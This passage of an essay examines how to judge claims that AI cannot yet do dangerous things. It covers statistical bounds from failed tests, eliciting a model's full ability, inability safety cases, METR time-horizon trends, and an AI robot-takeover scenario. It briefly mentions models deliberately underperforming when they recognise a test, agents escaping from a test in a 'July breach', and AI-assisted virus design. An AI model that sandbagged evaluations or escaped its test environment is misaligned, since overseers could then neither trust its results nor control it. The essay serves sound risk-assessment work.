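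Once he had considered code, he saw other dangers. He points out that nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and that AI will soon write most of it. If that software stopped working, people might starve before anyone could repair it. He ranks this danger fairly low, because people could probably use a rival company's AI to help with repairs. He worries most about a terrorist who uses AI both to design viruses and to break into automated laboratories that could make them.

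### A warning that was wrong

The same applies to false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and at first withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and fraud. It released the full model that November, and little of the misuse it had feared followed.

Around that time, OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the risks. Carlini went as Google's representative, planning to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious. He now says he was basically right, since GPT-2 caused "exactly zero damage to anyone". But he thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, which he considers worse than being wrong for the right reasons. GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who said that tools like it could one day cause harm were correct.

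People at that dinner discussed the claims that GPT-2 was dangerous and that cheap, fluent text would help fraudsters. The first claim was false because GPT-2 was too weak, so its failure was almost no evidence about whether the second was true. The phishing and romance-scam experiments have since confirmed the second.

Cautious warnings about a danger that begins at some unknown point will nearly always come too early, and people may then laugh at the warning that turns out to be right. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) illustrates this with a patient who takes 100 milligrams of an untested drug against a doctor's warning and is fine.

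This is a reasonable defence of people who warned early, but it could excuse any warning. If people give the same warning about every model, nobody can use it to tell which model is dangerous. A useful warning names the ability that would make a model dangerous, so that people can check whether the next model has it. OpenAI could have said in 2019 that it would worry once a model's emails fooled as many people as a human expert's. The experiment by Heiding and colleagues would then have shown in 2024 that models had reached that point.

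### What a failed test proves

Suppose testers give a model 100 chances to break into a practice network and it fails every time. The most they can conclude is that its success rate is probably low. If the true rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of no successes in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

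(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 100 of its attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A model that succeeded 3% of the time would break in about 30,000 times in a million attempts. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

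Repeated tries at the same task are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating one task a hundred times may therefore show little more than doing it once. If a test consists of ten tasks with ten tries each, and the model either always passes or always fails a given task, failing all ten tasks leaves an upper bound of 26% on its success rate, not the 3% that a hundred independent failures would give.

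The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. It is valid only if the tasks are a fair sample of what the model will face, but attackers choose easy targets.

### Bringing out a model's best

A model can score low because its testers failed to bring out its full ability. Getting a model's best performance, which is called elicitation, takes effort. METR's staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose the program that surrounds it and fix faults unrelated to its ability. They then run about a thousand attempts on a larger set, six per task. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough room to finish its reasoning and whether it cheated. The process usually takes one to two weeks, or longer if the test software breaks.

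If the testers skipped these steps, a model might fail because a tool returned an error or it ran out of tokens. Karvonen's chess model won far more games after he adjusted its internal activations, which is a small example of how much ability can stay hidden.

Testing a model without the tools it will have in use leads to the same mistake. A model that can't reliably multiply two twelve-digit numbers on its own can do so by running a one-line program, so a multiplication test without a code interpreter mostly measures unaided arithmetic. If anyone can download the model, testers also have to allow for whatever other people may add later, such as extra training that removes its refusals.

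Some failures could also be deliberate, because a model that recognises a test may do worse than it could.

### How an inability argument works

Developers sometimes have to turn test results into a case for releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how one might argue that a model isn't able to cause unacceptable harm through hacking. Their template works from the top down:

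1. The developer states the main claim, that the model doesn't have abilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer lists risk models, which are the ways the model could lead to serious harm.
3. For each one, the developer picks proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for the real attack.
4. The developer decides how to run each test, including what tools and help the model gets.
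5. If the model fails the tests, the developer argues back up the chain to the main claim.

The argument is that a model able to carry out the attack could also do the proxy task, so a model that fails the proxy task can't carry out the attack. Writing this down lets critics see which step to dispute. The list of risk models may be incomplete, the proxy may demand something that the real attack doesn't, or the testers may not have gotten the model to perform as well as it can. A list that included only human attackers, for example, would have missed the July breach, in which the agents escaped from the test itself.

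The argument that a model is too limited to do something dangerous also stops working when models start to pass the tests for it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model would help people make biological weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out. Since then, developers have had to rely more on arguments that safeguards and monitoring will work. But limited ability was still the main reason METR's reviewers accepted a low risk rating for Anthropic's models of mid-2026.

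### Using a trend

If a claim rests on failure so far, the natural thing to ask is how fast the failures are disappearing. METR's time horizon is the most widely used answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time that humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

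P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so an agent with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed at half of the tasks that take a person two hours. This doesn't mean the agent can work unattended for two hours, since it usually finishes tasks much faster than a person would.

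The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

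These numbers can be used to estimate roughly when a claim will stop being true. Suppose someone says that AI can't complete a software project that would take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours. Getting from 27 hours to 160 takes about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would complete half of such projects in about nine months. At the older rate, they would reach that point in about a year and a half. So anyone who makes the claim should expect to defend it again by 2028, unless they have a reason to think the trend won't continue.

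There are good reasons not to conclude more than that from the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

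Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that a higher benchmark score may show that a model is better but not how much better.

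The kind of task also matters. In METR's November tests, models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure was adjusted in the models' favour. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own experts may work up to ten times faster. If models were improving as fast at real work as on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean that their performance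 at real work was about 18 months behind. The article argues that they are improving more slowly at real work, so the delay is growing.

That is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast when AI will do most people's jobs, but it matters less for hacking. Like many break-ins, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. An attacker who can try again also doesn't need an 80% success rate.

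### Who has to prove what

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed as a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible.

The usual example is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and was annoyed. By his own account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

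Rutherford had good grounds for his statement, because the experiments of the time fired charged particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. Szilard's idea was to use neutrons, which have no charge and so enter a nucleus easily. If each reaction released two more neutrons, the process would sustain itself. Rutherford's statement was true of the method he knew, but not of this one. Szilard had no suitable element in 1933, though, and a sceptic could have pointed that out for the next five years, until chemists in Berlin split uranium.

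Clarke's law is a poor guide by itself, because people remember the scientists who wrongly called something impossible better than the many who correctly said that perpetual-motion machines wouldn't work.

Another mistake is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. Scott Alexander named this fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten post replying to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that no one could foresee the effects of the printing press and that no one can foresee those of AI. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many.

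Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, with killing everyone as just one of them, wouldn't make the risk 1%, because there is no reason to think all hundred are equally likely. Past frequencies don't help much either, because the estimate depends on which comparison one uses, and that choice needs an argument. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero, but by Alexander's account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%.

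Alexander's own advice for total ignorance, to assign a probability of 50%, doesn't work well, because three outcomes that exclude one another can't each have a 50% chance. He also passes quickly over a fair point of Cowen's. Destruction is easier to describe than the many ways life might carry on, so people who think about it for long enough can mistake a vivid story for a likely one.

People who tend to treat every imaginable harm as likely can check their estimates by adding them up. Someone who lists 200 AI disasters and gives each a 5% chance of happening this year is predicting about ten of them. If none happens, the estimates were much too high on average, although that doesn't refute any single one.

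The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a test that also applies to sceptics. The probability someone gives an event today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it later. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% should therefore think it at most 10% likely that they will ever put it at 10%. Otherwise they already expect to be more worried on average, and should be more worried now. Many people, including Carlsmith by his own account, became alarmed when they tried GPT-4, though they had known for years that better models were coming.

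It can still be reasonable to grow steadily more worried, within limits. Suppose there is an 80% chance that companies will build a certain kind of powerful AI, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. The risk of catastrophe today is then 8%. It will rise to 10% if the AI is built and fall to zero if it isn't. Someone who accepts these estimates will therefore probably become more worried, but only by a quarter.

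How much proof to demand also depends on how much damage a mistake would do. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above C/L. For example, a bank might be able to prevent a billion-dollar theft by spending a million dollars a year on human approval of an agent's payments. That is worth doing if the yearly chance of the theft is more than one in a thousand. If the bank ran a hundred independent tests, each representing one year, and the agent failed to carry out the theft in all of them, the upper bound on the yearly chance would be 3%, which is thirty times too high to justify dropping the precaution. The bank would need about 3,000 failures with no successes. A hobbyist who lets an agent sort holiday photos needs far less evidence.

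### Questions to ask

In a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, Noah Smith thinks that an AI replacing humanity with an army of robots is still some way off, because AI will need people to act for it in the physical world "for years to come" and lacks the long-term memory it would need to survive by itself. Six questions help to judge whether he is right.

1. What exactly can the system not do? Smith's claim is that AI can't run the whole chain that produces it, from mines to chip factories to robots. He doesn't claim that AI can't hurt anyone until then.
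2. What supports the claim? For robots, it is mostly failure so far, since he describes them as "still fairly rudimentary". For memory, it is the design of present models.
3. Which change would defeat it? Much better robots would defeat the first part. The part about memory is weaker, because an agent can keep notes in files and read them later.
4. How hard has anyone tried? No published test has asked an AI system to run a mine or a chip factory without staff. Narrower tests, such as keeping one production line going for a month, would give earlier warning.
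5. How fast are the failures disappearing? METR's horizons can't answer this, because they come mainly from software tasks. Factories also take years to build, so progress in software would take time to have its full effect.
6. Does the harm depend on it? An army of robots does. The engineered viruses that Smith fears most do not, and neither does a takeover in which people go on running the power stations.

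Smith's claim holds up fairly well for the next few years, but it would be better with a date. "Years to come" could mean 2029 or 2050, and people planning defences need to know which.
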